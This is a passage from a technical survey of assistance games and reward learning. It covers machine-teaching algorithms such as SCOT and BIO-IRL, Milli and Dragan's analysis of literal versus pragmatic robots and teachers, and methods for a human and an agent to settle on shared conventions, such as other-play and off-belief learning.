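where neither weight is positive. Grey must be at least 2.539 times as bad as white. A demonstration from the top right corner shows exactly this, and together with w_white ≤ 0 it defines the whole equivalence class. The weaker demonstration in their example shows only that grey is no better than white, so the learner might still think the two equally bad and walk through the grey cell.

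Volume is a poor guide to this target. If the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same cell, the two resulting inequalities force an exact equality, and the remaining weights form a flat slice with no volume. The algorithm then stops, even if some weights in that slice lead to bad behaviour elsewhere.

Brown and Niekum avoid volumes altogether. Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), has these steps:

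1. Compute the optimal policy and list the inequalities that define its equivalence class.
2. Remove every inequality that the others already imply.
3. Work out which of the remaining inequalities each possible demonstration would show.
4. Repeatedly pick the demonstration that shows the most inequalities still missing, until none are left.

They compared the methods on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features, where each demonstration was a single action in a single cell:

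| Method | Demonstrations | Cells where the learner acts wrongly | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| random optimal actions | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0 |
| SCOT without step 2 | 66.7 | 0.6% | 12.4 |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 1.0 |

The volume method stopped too early and taught worse than random choice. SCOT used about as many demonstrations as random choice and nearly eliminated the learner's mistakes. Brown and Niekum say that SCOT comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e of the smallest possible number of demonstrations, but that factor applies to how much a fixed number of greedy picks covers. The standard guarantee for the number of picks needed to cover all the inequalities is weaker, with a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of inequalities.

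### A learner that expects good examples

SCOT also gives the robot a way to read the human as a teacher. For any candidate reward function, the robot can work out which demonstrations a good teacher would have chosen and compare them with the ones it saw. Brown and Niekum's learner, Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL), scores a set of demonstrations D under a reward function R by

P(D | R) ∝ exp(−λ · gap(D, R)) × Π P(a | s, R).

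The product is the literal likelihood of the actions. The gap compares how closely the demonstrations D narrow the rewards down to the equivalence class of R with how closely the same number of SCOT's best demonstrations would. The parameter λ sets how strongly the robot assumes that it has a good teacher, and λ = 0 gives standard Bayesian IRL.

Suppose one demonstration fits reward functions A and B equally well. If A were true, no other single demonstration would score higher, so the gap between its score and the best score is 0. If B were true, this demonstration would score 0.6 and the best one 0.9, a gap of 0.3. Starting from even odds, the robot gives A a probability of 57% at λ = 1 and 95% at λ = 10, while a literal robot would stay at 50%.

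Brown and Niekum give the example of a row of orange, white and black cells with one demonstrated path that several policies could explain. Standard IRL treats those policies as equally likely, but BIO-IRL favours the one in which orange and black are equally good and both better than white. If black were the best colour, a good teacher would have started at the left end and walked all the way to the right.

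The experiment used a simulated table with a bin in each corner and 36 starting positions for a ball. SCOT chose demonstrations for 50 random reward functions, and BIO-IRL needed fewer demonstrations than standard Bayesian IRL to learn a good policy. The test strongly favoured BIO-IRL, because BIO-IRL also uses SCOT to model its teacher. With λ set to 100, a gap of only 0.05 makes a reward function about 150 times less likely, so a human teacher who missed the best starting point would mislead the learner badly.

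BIO-IRL strengthens the robot's inferences, but the robot can still mistake signals for preferences. The formula still includes the literal likelihood, so a teacher who takes a detour to show the robot something appears to like the detour. The pragmatic robots in assistance games can avoid this mistake because they expect the teacher to give up some reward to inform them.

### One environment may not be enough

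How much a demonstration reveals about the reward also depends on the environment. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. In a house where every route to the kitchen crosses exactly three squares of rug, for example, no choice of route reveals whether the owner minds people walking on the rug. The rug adds the same amount to every route, so any weight on it fits the demonstrations equally well. A robot that infers the wrong weight may then act badly in a house with a way around the rug.

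One round of pragmatic reasoning would not help in the first house either, because literal humans behave the same way there whatever they think of the rug, so the teacher has to move to the second house.

Larian and colleagues extend SCOT to choose the environments as well. Their algorithm first picks the environments that together reveal the most inequalities, then picks feedback within them. The feedback can be a demonstration, a comparison of two paths, a correction or an emergency stop. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards most in their example, because a demonstration compares each action with all its alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best, because a demonstration never shows how the teacher ranks two bad paths.

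The simulations tested the method in two grid domains, each with 50 layouts that shared one reward function. Ten of the 50 were held out of the teaching. After the method's lessons, the robot's regret on those unseen layouts was zero in one domain and close to zero in the other, while random feedback with the same budget left more regret in both. The chosen lessons also used fewer layouts. With demonstrations as feedback, the method used an average of 4.3 layouts in the first domain and 5.5 in the second, compared with 5.2 and 7.1 for random feedback.

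The robot in these tests is literal, and its teacher is an error-free program that knows the true reward function and every training layout. The results therefore show how much a literal robot can learn from excellent lessons, but a real user would have to find those lessons without the program's help. Larian and colleagues leave noisy human feedback for later work.

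## What happens if the robot expects teaching and the person is not teaching?

A person who is allowed to walk on the grass sometimes takes the pavement. A pragmatic robot expects her to cross the grass to show that this is allowed, so when she takes the pavement, the robot becomes too confident that walking on the grass is banned. A literal robot watching a person who is teaching makes the opposite mistake and stays too uncertain about the rule. Milli and Dragan asked which mistake does more harm and proved an answer for every game in which the human and robot share a payoff.

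### The ranking and its proof

Let U(H, R) be the payoff that a human H and a robot R earn together. It can be the reward they collect or the accuracy of the robot's inference. In Milli and Dragan's numbering, H0 and R0 are the literal human and robot, H1 is the pedagogic human and R1 is the pragmatic robot. Then

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1).

The proof needs one line for each sign:

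1. R1 is the best response to H1, so R0 cannot do better with her.
2. H1 does at least as well with R0 as H0 does, because Milli and Dragan define her that way.
3. R0 is the best response to H0, so R1 cannot do better with her.

The second and fourth payoffs are those of the two mismatched pairs, so a literal robot with a teacher never earns less than a pragmatic robot with a literal human. The same proof works at any depth of reasoning, as long as the two levels are consecutive.

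The grass example illustrates the ranking with numbers. Let the payoff be the natural logarithm of the probability the robot assigns to the truth, averaged over two equally likely cases, a ban and no ban. The payoff is 0 when the robot is certain and right, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. A robot maximises its average payoff by believing exactly what Bayes' rule gives it, so each robot is the best response to the human it expects. The teacher has reasoned for one round, so she crosses the lawn 3/4 of the time when it is allowed.

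| Human | Robot | Belief in a ban after a walk on the pavement | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | pragmatic | 4/5 | −0.313 |
| teacher | literal | 2/3 | −0.340 |
| literal | literal | 2/3 | −0.477 |
| literal | pragmatic | 4/5 | −0.514 |

In the last row, a human who may use the grass takes the pavement half the time, and the robot then assigns the truth a probability of only 1/5. A human who is banned from the grass always takes the pavement, and the robot then assigns the truth a probability of 4/5. The payoff is 1/2 × 1/2 × ln(1/5) + 1/2 × ln(4/5) = −0.514.

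The second line of the proof is the one that needs checking in practice. Milli and Dragan require only that the teacher do no worse than the literal human, not that she pick the best evidence. Yet their example formula, in which she picks evidence in proportion to the literal robot's belief, can break even this weaker condition. Suppose a human has two possible goals and eleven actions. With the first goal, a literal human takes the first action 90% of the time and each of the other ten 1%. With the second goal, she takes the first action 10% of the time and each of the others 9%. A literal robot that guesses the likelier goal is right 90% of the time.

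Suppose she now follows the formula. If she has the first goal, action 1 has a weight of 0.9 and each of the ten poor alternatives has a weight of 0.1. Together the alternatives outweigh action 1, so she takes it only 47% of the time. Over both goals, the literal robot now guesses right 73% of the time. A pragmatic robot with a literal human would still be right 90% of the time, so that is now the better of the two mismatches. The theorem still holds because she does not count as a teacher under its definition, but a designer who relies on it has to know that people's teaching helps a literal robot. It did in Ho and colleagues' tile experiment, where a standard IRL algorithm learned more from people who were showing the task.

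### Which robot to build

A designer can choose the robot but not the human. According to the ranking, the pragmatic robot does at least as well as the literal robot with a teacher, and the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic one with a literal human, so the better choice depends on the human. The literal robot's worst-case payoff, U(H0, R0), is at least as high as the pragmatic robot's, U(H0, R1).

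A designer who cares about the average needs the sizes of the gaps. Let G be what the pragmatic robot gains over the literal one when the human teaches, and let L be what it loses when she doesn't. The pragmatic robot is the better choice when the chance that she teaches is above

L / (L + G).

In the grass example G = 0.027 and L = 0.037, so the break-even chance is about 0.57.

That number depends heavily on the payoff and on how consistently the teacher teaches. Take the short cut from the previous section, which earns 3 if the grass is allowed and loses 1 if it isn't. After a walk on the pavement, the literal robot takes the short cut and the pragmatic robot doesn't. Combining each payoff with two kinds of teacher gives these break-even chances:

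| Payoff | Teacher crosses 3/4 of the time | Teacher always crosses |
|---|---|---|
| log of the belief in the truth | 0.57 | never worth it |
| reward from the short cut | 0.67 | 0.33 |

In Milli and Dragan's drawing of the example, the teacher always crosses when crossing is allowed, so the pragmatic robot becomes certain of a ban after seeing one walk on the pavement. Under the logarithmic payoff, being certain of something false is infinitely bad, so the pragmatic robot is the wrong choice if there is any chance that the human is literal. Under the short-cut payoff, the same mistake makes the robot miss a reward of 3 at worst, and the pragmatic robot is worth building if one person in three teaches.

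The break-even chance that the human is teaching is lower still in Malik and colleagues' simulated kitchen. With humans who sometimes made mistakes, expecting teaching raised the robot's success rate by 22 percentage points when the human taught and lowered it by 7 when she didn't, so the break-even chance is 0.07/(0.07 + 0.22), or 24%.

### People who were asked to teach

Milli and Dragan then tested the ranking on real demonstrations from the tile experiment. In that experiment, sixty people had either done the task or shown it to a partner, and there were eight possible reward functions.

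The robots used the models from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018), which include the belief bonus κ. Each robot saw a path and chose the reward function that was most likely under its model. Milli and Dragan measured how often it chose correctly, where a random guess would be correct one time in eight.

As the theory predicted, the pragmatic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot was with people who were teaching. The theory also predicted that the pragmatic robot would be the more accurate one with people who were teaching, but the literal robot did slightly better, by a margin that could be due to chance. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the model, the pragmatic robot was more accurate, as expected. The second prediction therefore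 failed because of differences between the model and the people.

The researchers' explanation was that some people they had asked to teach did not really do so. Of the two models, the literal one better described 89.7% of the people doing the task, but the pedagogic one better described only 70.0% of those asked to teach.

Ho and colleagues found similar variety with a different test in *Communication in Action*. For each person, they compared a planner rewarded only for points with one whose reward also depends on the watcher's beliefs, which has three extra parameters. If the extra parameters were useless, the test statistic would average about 3. It averaged 3.5 among people doing the task and 13.5 among people showing it. But the standard deviation in the showing group was 8.8, so some people in that group are hard to tell apart from people who were not teaching.

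Milli and Dragan tried two ways of mixing the pedagogic and literal models of people. In the first, each simulated person was either wholly pedagogic or wholly literal. When 70% of the people were pedagogic, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

In the second mixture, the person follows the pedagogic model with probability α at each step and the literal model otherwise. Over the whole teaching group, α = 0.5 fitted best, but even α = 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than either pure model. A little mixing helps because one surprising step can ruin a pure model's fit. If the pedagogic model gives a step a probability of one in a million and the literal model gives it 30%, a mixture with 1% of the literal model gives it 0.3%, which is 3,000 times higher than the pedagogic model alone. The pragmatic robot was 97% accurate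 when every simulated person had α = 0.5. Its accuracy fell to 90% when each simulated person had the α that fitted a real participant, because those values tended to cluster at two separate levels.

These simulations explain only part of the result. Even at 90%, the pragmatic robot would have beaten the literal one, but with real people it did not. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified, and that these departures affect the literal robot less.

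The coloured-tile example from the section on choosing evidence suggests one such way, the unfinished lesson. Both colours are safe, but a person may show only one of them. Let the pragmatic robot expect a teacher with κ = 4 and β = 1. Its belief in the truth then compares with the literal robot's like this:

| Her route | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| white only | 0.20 | 0.07 |
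| orange | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| orange and purple | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a person shows that orange is safe and doesn't bother with purple, the literal robot still learns about orange. The pragmatic robot also infers from the missing purple tile, with 73% confidence, that purple is dangerous. This person is trying to teach, but she teaches less than the model predicts.

The amount of noise each robot expects may also matter. In 2018, Ho and colleagues set the parameters by eye to make simulated paths look like human ones. They gave the simulated person doing the task a β of 12.5 but gave the literal observer a β of only 1/3. With a β of 1/3, the observer treats a needless step onto a dangerous tile as about half as likely as a step onto a safe one, whereas with 12.5 it would treat that step as practically impossible. Milli and Dragan reused these parameters. A literal robot that expects so much noise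 draws only weak conclusions from what it sees, so odd behaviour misleads it less. Its robustness could therefore come partly from expecting a noisy human, and a designer can make a pragmatic robot expect one too.

Milli and Dragan draw a practical lesson that does not depend on settling this. Designers could build robots that are easier to teach, rather than robots that make stronger assumptions about people, and simple literal robots may be the easiest. The middle of the ranking supports this suggestion, because a literal robot does at least as well when its user teaches as when the user does not, so the designer does not need to know how many users will teach.

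### Better prediction, worse inference

Milli and Dragan gave the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of people, but the robot inferred the reward function no better than before. The new model, the step-by-step mixture, predicted the teaching group's paths much better than either pure model.

The reason is that a robot uses its model of the human backwards. The model gives the probability of an action under each goal, but the robot needs the probability of each goal after an action, and a model can improve at the first while getting worse at the second. Milli and Dragan prove that this can happen with two goals, three actions and nine observations. Under the first goal, people take action 1 twice and action 2 once. Under the second, they take action 2 twice and action 3 four times. Two models compete:

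| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First goal, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Second goal, model A | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Second goal, model B | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the observed frequencies exactly, and the nine actions are four times as probable under A as under B. But the robot has to tell the goals apart, and only action 2 leaves it in doubt, since action 1 proves the first goal and action 3 proves the second. After action 2, a robot with model A and even starting odds gives each goal 1/2. A robot with model B gives the second goal 2/3. People took action 2 three times, twice with the second goal, so the probability that the robots give to the true goals is (1/2)³ = 0.125 with model A and (1/3)(2/3)² = 0.148 with model B. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would make B the worse model and contradict the claim.)

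Model B wins here because its error happens to make up for the robot's wrong starting odds. The robot starts with even odds, but six of the nine observations come from the second goal. If it started with the correct odds of 1 to 2, it would reach the same beliefs with model A as it does now with model B. Wrong starting odds cannot explain what went wrong in the tile experiment, because every participant demonstrated all eight reward functions and even odds were therefore correct.

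The claim still holds when the starting odds are right, as long as neither model is perfect. Suppose the person first leaves the start by one of four equally good moves, always the same one, which reveals nothing about her goal. She then crosses the orange tile 90% of the time if orange is safe and 10% of the time if it is dangerous. One model predicts the first move correctly but assumes she crosses half the time either way, so it gives every path she takes a probability of 0.5. Another model treats the four first moves as equally likely but predicts the crossing correctly, so it gives her usual paths a probability of 0.9/4 = 0.225. The first model predicts her better on every path she takes, but a robot using it learns nothing about orange, while a robot using the second becomes 90% sure whether orange is safe and is right nine times out of ten.

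A long walk across a grid involves many incidental choices of this kind, and a model can get most of its predictive score by predicting them well. One could instead fit the model to maximise the probability it gives to the true goals. Milli and Dragan note that this is much harder to compute, because it requires a sum over every possible goal for each candidate model.

### A robot that people can steer

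In their 2026 paper, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that accuracy is the wrong test. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what the human does, which gives her more control over the outcome even if the robot's model of her is wrong. They also expect it to be less prone to the overconfidence that researchers have found in literal robots.

The block game is a good test of this because the literal robot does worst there. When the robot's starting belief b that the person wants both blocks at the side is below 1/3, nothing she does gets it to build that arrangement.

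If neither player makes errors, the literal robot always ends up with one of each, whether or not the person teaches. It earns 0 when she wants both at the side (probability b) and 2 when she doesn't, for an average of 2 − 2b. The pragmatic robot treats a block at the side as a request for both at the side. If she teaches, it always builds the right structure and earns 2. If she is literal and wants one of each, she starts at the side half the time, and the robot then builds the wrong structure and earns 0. Its average with a literal human is therefore 2b + (1 − b) × 1 = 1 + b.

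Setting the two robots equal gives a break-even chance of teaching of (1 − 3b)/(1 − b).

| Belief b that she wants both at the side | Literal robot, either human | Pragmatic robot, literal human | Pragmatic robot, teacher | Break-even chance of teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 2 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 1.10 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.01 | 2 | 0.98 |

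At b = 1/3 and above, the two robots act identically. Just below 1/3, the pragmatic robot does better on average even if few people teach. When the robot is already fairly sure that the person wants one of each, the pragmatic robot does worse on average unless nearly everyone teaches. If 70% of users taught, as the fits to the tile data might suggest, the pragmatic robot would do better than the other at b = 0.2 and worse at b = 0.1.

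Lazarski and Fernández Fisac are right that the pragmatic robot gives the person control, though the reason is a little surprising. That robot puts its block at the side whatever she does, so she alone decides the final structure. If she starts at the side, both blocks end up there, and if she starts on top, there is one block in each place. The literal robot changes its move in response to hers, which cancels the effect of her choice.

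This kind of control is only useful to someone who knows she has it. Among literal humans, switching to the pragmatic robot raises the payoff from 0 to 2 for those who want both blocks at the side and lowers it from 2 to 1 for those who want one of each. When b is small, the second group is much larger. They lose because they don't know that the robot now treats their first block as a message.

Users could learn how the pragmatic robot interprets their moves, however. A user who wants one of each and sees the robot finish the wrong structure can start on top the next time. With the literal robot, a user who wants both at the side can't correct the mistake within a single game. She can if the robot remembers earlier games, because each block she puts at the side doubles the odds it gives to that goal. Starting from b = 0.2, the robot gets it right by the third game, and starting from b = 0.01,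 by the seventh. The case for the pragmatic robot is therefore strongest where mistakes are serious and the game is rarely repeated, provided that the user already knows how the robot interprets her moves. It is weaker when someone uses the robot for the first time. The block study had no human participants, so how quickly people would learn the robot's interpretation remains open.

### Working out whether she is teaching

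The robot can keep a belief over pairs of a goal and a kind of human, and update it by Bayes' rule, so it need not assume one kind of human. In the block game, a robot that knows the probability p that the person teaches switches its reply exactly at the break-even point, so it always does as well as the better of the two fixed robots.

In the grass example, suppose teaching and literal humans are equally common. After a walk on the pavement, this robot believes in a ban with probability 8/11, or 73%, which lies between the literal robot's 67% and the pragmatic robot's 80%. Under the logarithmic payoff it compares with the others like this:

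| Robot | With a teacher | With a literal human | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| literal | −0.340 | −0.477 | −0.409 |
| pragmatic | −0.313 | −0.514 | −0.413 |
| unsure which she is | −0.322 | −0.484 | −0.403 |

A robot that is unsure whether the person is teaching does slightly better on average than one that assumes either answer. Most of the benefit would have to come from learning over time which kind of human it is dealing with, and the lawn example provides little evidence of that. If the grass is banned, a teacher and a literal human both always keep to the pavement, so the robot can't tell them apart however many walks it sees. If the grass is allowed, a teacher crosses it 3/4 of the time and a literal human 1/2, and the robot would need about 23 walks to be 95% sure that she is teaching. By then it already knows the grass is allowed, because it learned that from her first crossing,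 so knowing her habits is useful only if it carries the knowledge over to the next task.

Milli and Dragan describe their mixture experiment as a test of a robot that estimates how pedagogic each person is, and they report that this estimation made no difference. But in the results they plot, the robot uses one value of α for everybody. A robot that estimated α separately for each person while watching her could do better or worse.

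Ho and colleagues built an observer closer to this idea, which jointly infers the reward function and whether the demonstrator means to inform. When they gave it the paths from the tile experiment, it learned more about the rewards from the showing group and also rated that group as more intentionally informative. The second effect was statistically clear but smaller, with a coefficient of 0.09 against 0.23 for the observer's belief in the right rewards. Human paths therefore contain some evidence of the intention to teach, but it is weak.

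Other detectors rely on evidence that a person who wasn't teaching would rarely produce. In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (2022), an artificial learner watches a tutor pick up coloured balls, of which purple ones are the most common. If the tutor's picks look improbable for a naive tutor five times in a row, the learner infers that the tutor is avoiding purple on purpose and that purple balls don't help with the goal. This crude rule would miss a teacher who gives only two or three demonstrations. Not every learner described as pragmatic has such a detector. The learner in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) gets better at inferring a demonstrator's goals without checking whether the demonstrator is teaching.

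The simplest method is to tell the robot whether the person is teaching. Ho and colleagues did the equivalent with human observers, using the same 464 demonstrations for everyone. They told only some observers that the demonstrator knew about them and was trying to show which colours were safe. Each observer then judged the three colours. Watching someone who really was showing the task raised the odds of a correct judgement by a factor of 1.5, and being told about the teaching raised them by a factor of 1.14.

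Ho and colleagues found no significant sign that being told about teaching hurt the observers who were watching people merely do the task, although in theory it should have. Their estimates suggest that the information helped these observers slightly too, but are too imprecise to rule out a small loss. They also report that their literal and pragmatic model observers showed the same general pattern on the same paths, which is hard to reconcile with Milli and Dragan's finding that expecting teaching did not help.

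The two analyses score the robot differently, which may account for some of the gap. Ho and colleagues count each colour separately, while Milli and Dragan count a guess as correct only if all three colours are right. If a robot is right about each colour 90% of the time, independently, it gets the whole reward function right only 73% of the time. A robot that draws strong conclusions can do better on most colours but worse on the stricter count if its errors are spread across demonstrations instead of concentrated in a few.

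## How can a human and a robot settle on the same code?

A robot that correctly assumes the human is teaching can still misread her, because one game can have several equilibria in which her actions mean different things. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a human presses a red or a blue button to ask a robot for a red or a blue object. She should press the blue button for the blue object if the robot interprets it that way, but for the red object if the robot interprets it as a request for red. In either case the robot should keep its interpretation, so both codes are equilibria, and both always get her the right object.

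If the human uses one code and the robot uses the other, the robot brings the wrong object. If each picks a code at random, they agree half the time, so the robot brings the right object half the time, the same as if it ignored the buttons.

### Computing a code is not agreeing on it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that computing an optimal pair of policies does not solve the game, because a real robot also faces coordination problems and uncertainty about what its partner will do. A designer can install the robot's policy but can only hope that the user follows the matching one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the computed pair might still help train people to teach, but they left open how two independent players come to have matching policies.

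Boutilier (1999) pointed out in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* that a coordination problem makes it hard to say what a situation is worth. Suppose a human presses a button to tell a robot which of two objects to bring. The right object is worth 1 and the wrong one nothing, but the robot can also bring both slowly, which is worth 0.6. A planner that assumes both players will follow an optimal pair of strategies values the buttons at 1, so it never has the robot bring both. For two strangers who play once, the buttons are worth only 0.5, and bringing both is better. Boutilier's method includes the players' way of coordinating in the state that the planner tracks, so an agent can compare the likely losses from a mismatch with the later gains, and avoid the coordination problem if it isn't worth the risk.

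Over ten rounds, the buttons become the better choice. If the robot always reads them the same way, the human knows after one press which code it uses. She loses half a round on average, so the team earns 9.5, compared with 6 for bringing both objects every time. The human has to adapt because the robot never sees the reward, and the robot helps most by keeping its reading the same.

### When a code can exist at all

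A small example shows when mutual reasoning can support a code. There are two equally likely goals and two actions of equal cost, and the payoff is the probability the robot gives to the true goal. Each goal has a "matching" action, such as pressing the red button for the red object, and the human takes it with probability p whichever goal she has. By Bayes' rule, the robot then gives probability p to the goal that matches the action it saw. The matching action therefore gives her a payoff of p, and the other action gives 1 − p.

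The difference between these payoffs is m = 2p − 1. It is 0 if her choice has nothing to do with her goal, 1 if she always takes the matching action and −1 if she never does. If she is Boltzmann-rational, then p = 1/(1 + exp(−βm)), and writing this in terms of m alone gives the equilibrium condition

m = tanh(βm/2).

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that passes through 0 and levels off at −1 and 1. One solution is always m = 0, where she presses at random, so the robot learns nothing and she has no reason to prefer either button. The curve's slope at 0 is β/2, so for β up to 2 it meets the straight line m only at 0, and there is no other solution. Above β = 2 there are two more solutions, a code and its mirror image.

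| β | p in the code | p in the mirrored code | Robot's average belief in the truth, same code | Average belief, opposite codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 2.5 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

When the human is more reliable, a shared code helps more and a mismatch hurts more by the same amount, so two players who choose their codes at random average 0.50 in every row.

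Above β = 2, the uninformative solution is also unstable, because each round of mutual reasoning multiplies a small lean toward either code by about β/2. At β = 5, a human who starts out taking the matching action 50.5% of the time takes it 99% of the time after seven rounds. If she starts at 49.5%, she ends up at the mirrored code, so whatever creates the initial lean determines which code they settle on. Sinkhorn iteration would leave either lean unchanged because it preserves cross-ratios.

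### Focal points

People often solve such problems by using what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points. In his best-known puzzle, two friends who have lost each other in New York must each decide where to go to meet. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give noon as the usual choice of meeting time. With the buttons, the obvious choice is to pair blue with blue. Fisac and colleagues expect that robots will need to take such preferences into account to work well with people.

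Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) point out in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that a focal point depends on labels that mean something to both players. No pairing stands out to a robot whose software lists the buttons as input 1 and input 2, or to a user who can't tell red from blue.

Fisac and colleagues cite Shafto and colleagues' experiments as evidence that people are good at finding equilibria. But every point in the rectangle game was truthfully labeled as inside or outside the rectangle, so even a literal learner could start from what the label meant. The experiments are weak evidence about signals like the buttons, which mean nothing until the players agree on a meaning.

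### Starting from what an action does

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac start with the literal human, whose choices in the block game determined which placement stood for which goal.

The button example shows the same effect if the matching action also earns 0.1 for the task. The condition becomes m = tanh(β(m + 0.1)/2). At β = 5, a literal human takes the matching action 62% of the time, and two rounds of reasoning raise this to 98%. The mirrored code remains an equilibrium until the matching action earns more than about 0.36. Below that, the players avoid it because they both start reasoning from the literal human. If the robot already used the mirrored code, the human's best response would be to use it too.

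Message costs can also help a human and a robot settle on the same code. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) presents a method for agents that have to communicate with partners they have never met, using messages with no prior meaning. It attributes the feasibility of this task to messages having a cost and some meanings being more common than others. Suppose there are two objects, and the human wants the red one 80% of the time. A single press costs nothing and a double press costs 0.2. Using the single press for red costs 0.04 on average, while using the double press for red costs 0.16, so two strangers who both look for the lowest-cost code will choose the same one. If she wanted each object equally often, both codes would cost 0.1 and the strangers would again have no reason to prefer either.

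### Keeping trained agents from inventing private codes

The same problem arises when agents from separate training runs have to cooperate. Hu and colleagues illustrate it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward of 1 if they pull the same one. Nothing distinguishes the levers, so they succeed a tenth of the time. If the reward for one lever is only 0.9, agents that train together (self-play) settle on one of the other nine and always get 1 with each other, but they match a partner from another run only about one time in nine.

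Other-play trains an agent with a partner whose labels for equivalent options change at random. Suppose two players score only if they pull the same lever, and nine levers are worth 1 while a tenth is worth 0.9. The agent can't count on its partner to pick the same one of the nine, so it learns to pull the tenth, which its partner can also single out. Reasoning up from a player who acts at random doesn't lead to this choice, because the first player above the random one expects 0.1 from a lever worth 1 and only 0.09 from the tenth.

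Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and giving a hint uses up one of a limited supply of tokens. Out of a maximum score of 25, self-play agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other training runs. Other-play raised the average with agents from other runs to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which of their own cards they could play.

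Twenty people from a board game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, averaging 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. The sample is small, but the other-play agent scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons on the same deck and tied in two. The self-play agent in this test had averaged 20.99 with separately trained copies of itself, so agreement among similar programs is weak evidence that people will understand them.

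For the red and blue buttons, the result of other-play depends on a list of symmetries that the designer has to supply. If the list includes swapping the two buttons, the agents can't rely on either code, and the robot guesses. If it includes only exchanging red and blue everywhere at once, the agents can still use either code, because the exchange leaves each one unchanged. Agents from different runs could then still settle on different codes. Something similar happened in Hanabi, where one other-play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

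In *Off-Belief Learning*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021) control the starting point instead. Their agent interprets past actions as if a fixed base policy had produced them, but plans assuming everyone will follow the new policy from now on. They proved that, for a given level of randomness in the agent's choices, each base policy leads to exactly one new policy, so separate training runs should agree. If the base policy is random, an agent learns from a hint only what the rules guarantee, such as that a card is green. Such agents averaged 20.92 points in Hanabi without any conventions. The designer can repeat the process with the new policy as the base, much as rational speech act models build on a literal listener.

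In an assistance game, the robot would learn nothing about the goal from a human following a random base policy, because a random walker crosses the lawn equally often whether or not it is allowed. The robot would act on its prior, and a human who knew this would pursue her goal without trying to teach, which makes her close to the literal human. After one repetition, the robot would assume she is literal and she would teach it, and after another the robot would be pragmatic. The method would therefore produce the familiar sequence of players without starting from a model of people. The red and blue buttons would also remain meaningless at every level, because the human would keep pressing them at random.

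So both methods avoid conflicting interpretations of the buttons by not using them to communicate. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) objects more generally that removing arbitrary conventions does not tell agents what to coordinate around, and proposes using shared attention as the signal. A user who looks at the object she wants while pressing a button would give the robot a reason to favor one meaning of that button, if it can follow her gaze.

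### What both players have to know

The human and the robot need to agree on the rest of the game as well as the code. The equilibrium models assume that both know the prior, the set of possible goals and the order of moves, and that the human also knows what the robot currently believes.

Suppose the human wants the red object and thinks the robot considers both objects equally likely to be her goal, when it is actually 90% sure that she wants the blue one. She presses red, following the code with the reliability listed in the table for β = 2.5. If the robot had started with even odds, it would now be 86% sure that she wants red. Instead, its belief in red rises from 10% to only 40%, and it brings the blue object. A second press would have raised that belief to 79%, but she had no reason to think she needed one.

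A missing goal does more damage, because no number of presses can correct it. If she wants the robot to leave both objects alone, but its list contains only "fetch red" and "fetch blue", it will treat anything she does as evidence for one of those two. Extra goals can also cause misunderstanding when a signal relies on an unused option. In Malik and colleagues' kitchen, waiting meant "sandwich" because the only alternative was soup. A robot that also considered pancakes would have less reason to interpret waiting that way.

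Papers differ in the order of moves, and that order determines which actions can be replies. Suppose the robot reaches for an object before it sees which button the human pressed, but she thinks it reached afterwards. If it reaches for the wrong object, she will conclude that it uses the mirrored code. On the next round she presses the other button. The robot sees the press this time and brings the wrong object, because she changed a code that was working.

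The robot's beliefs are the hardest of the four for the human to know. She could work them out by repeating the robot's calculation if they shared a prior and she knew its model of her. In the grass example, if she mistakes a literal robot for a pragmatic one, she stops teaching after one walk on the pavement, and the robot takes the short cut over forbidden grass. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, by Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, proves a related result about the human's own beliefs. She can form well-calibrated beliefs about the world if she knows the assistant's policy or has accurate odds over its possible policies. If the policy changes between rounds, she also has to know the rule by which it changes, which users rarely know when their assistant gets a software update.

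### When the assistant has private information too

Emmons and colleagues study games in which each player can see things the other cannot, so the assistant also has something to communicate.

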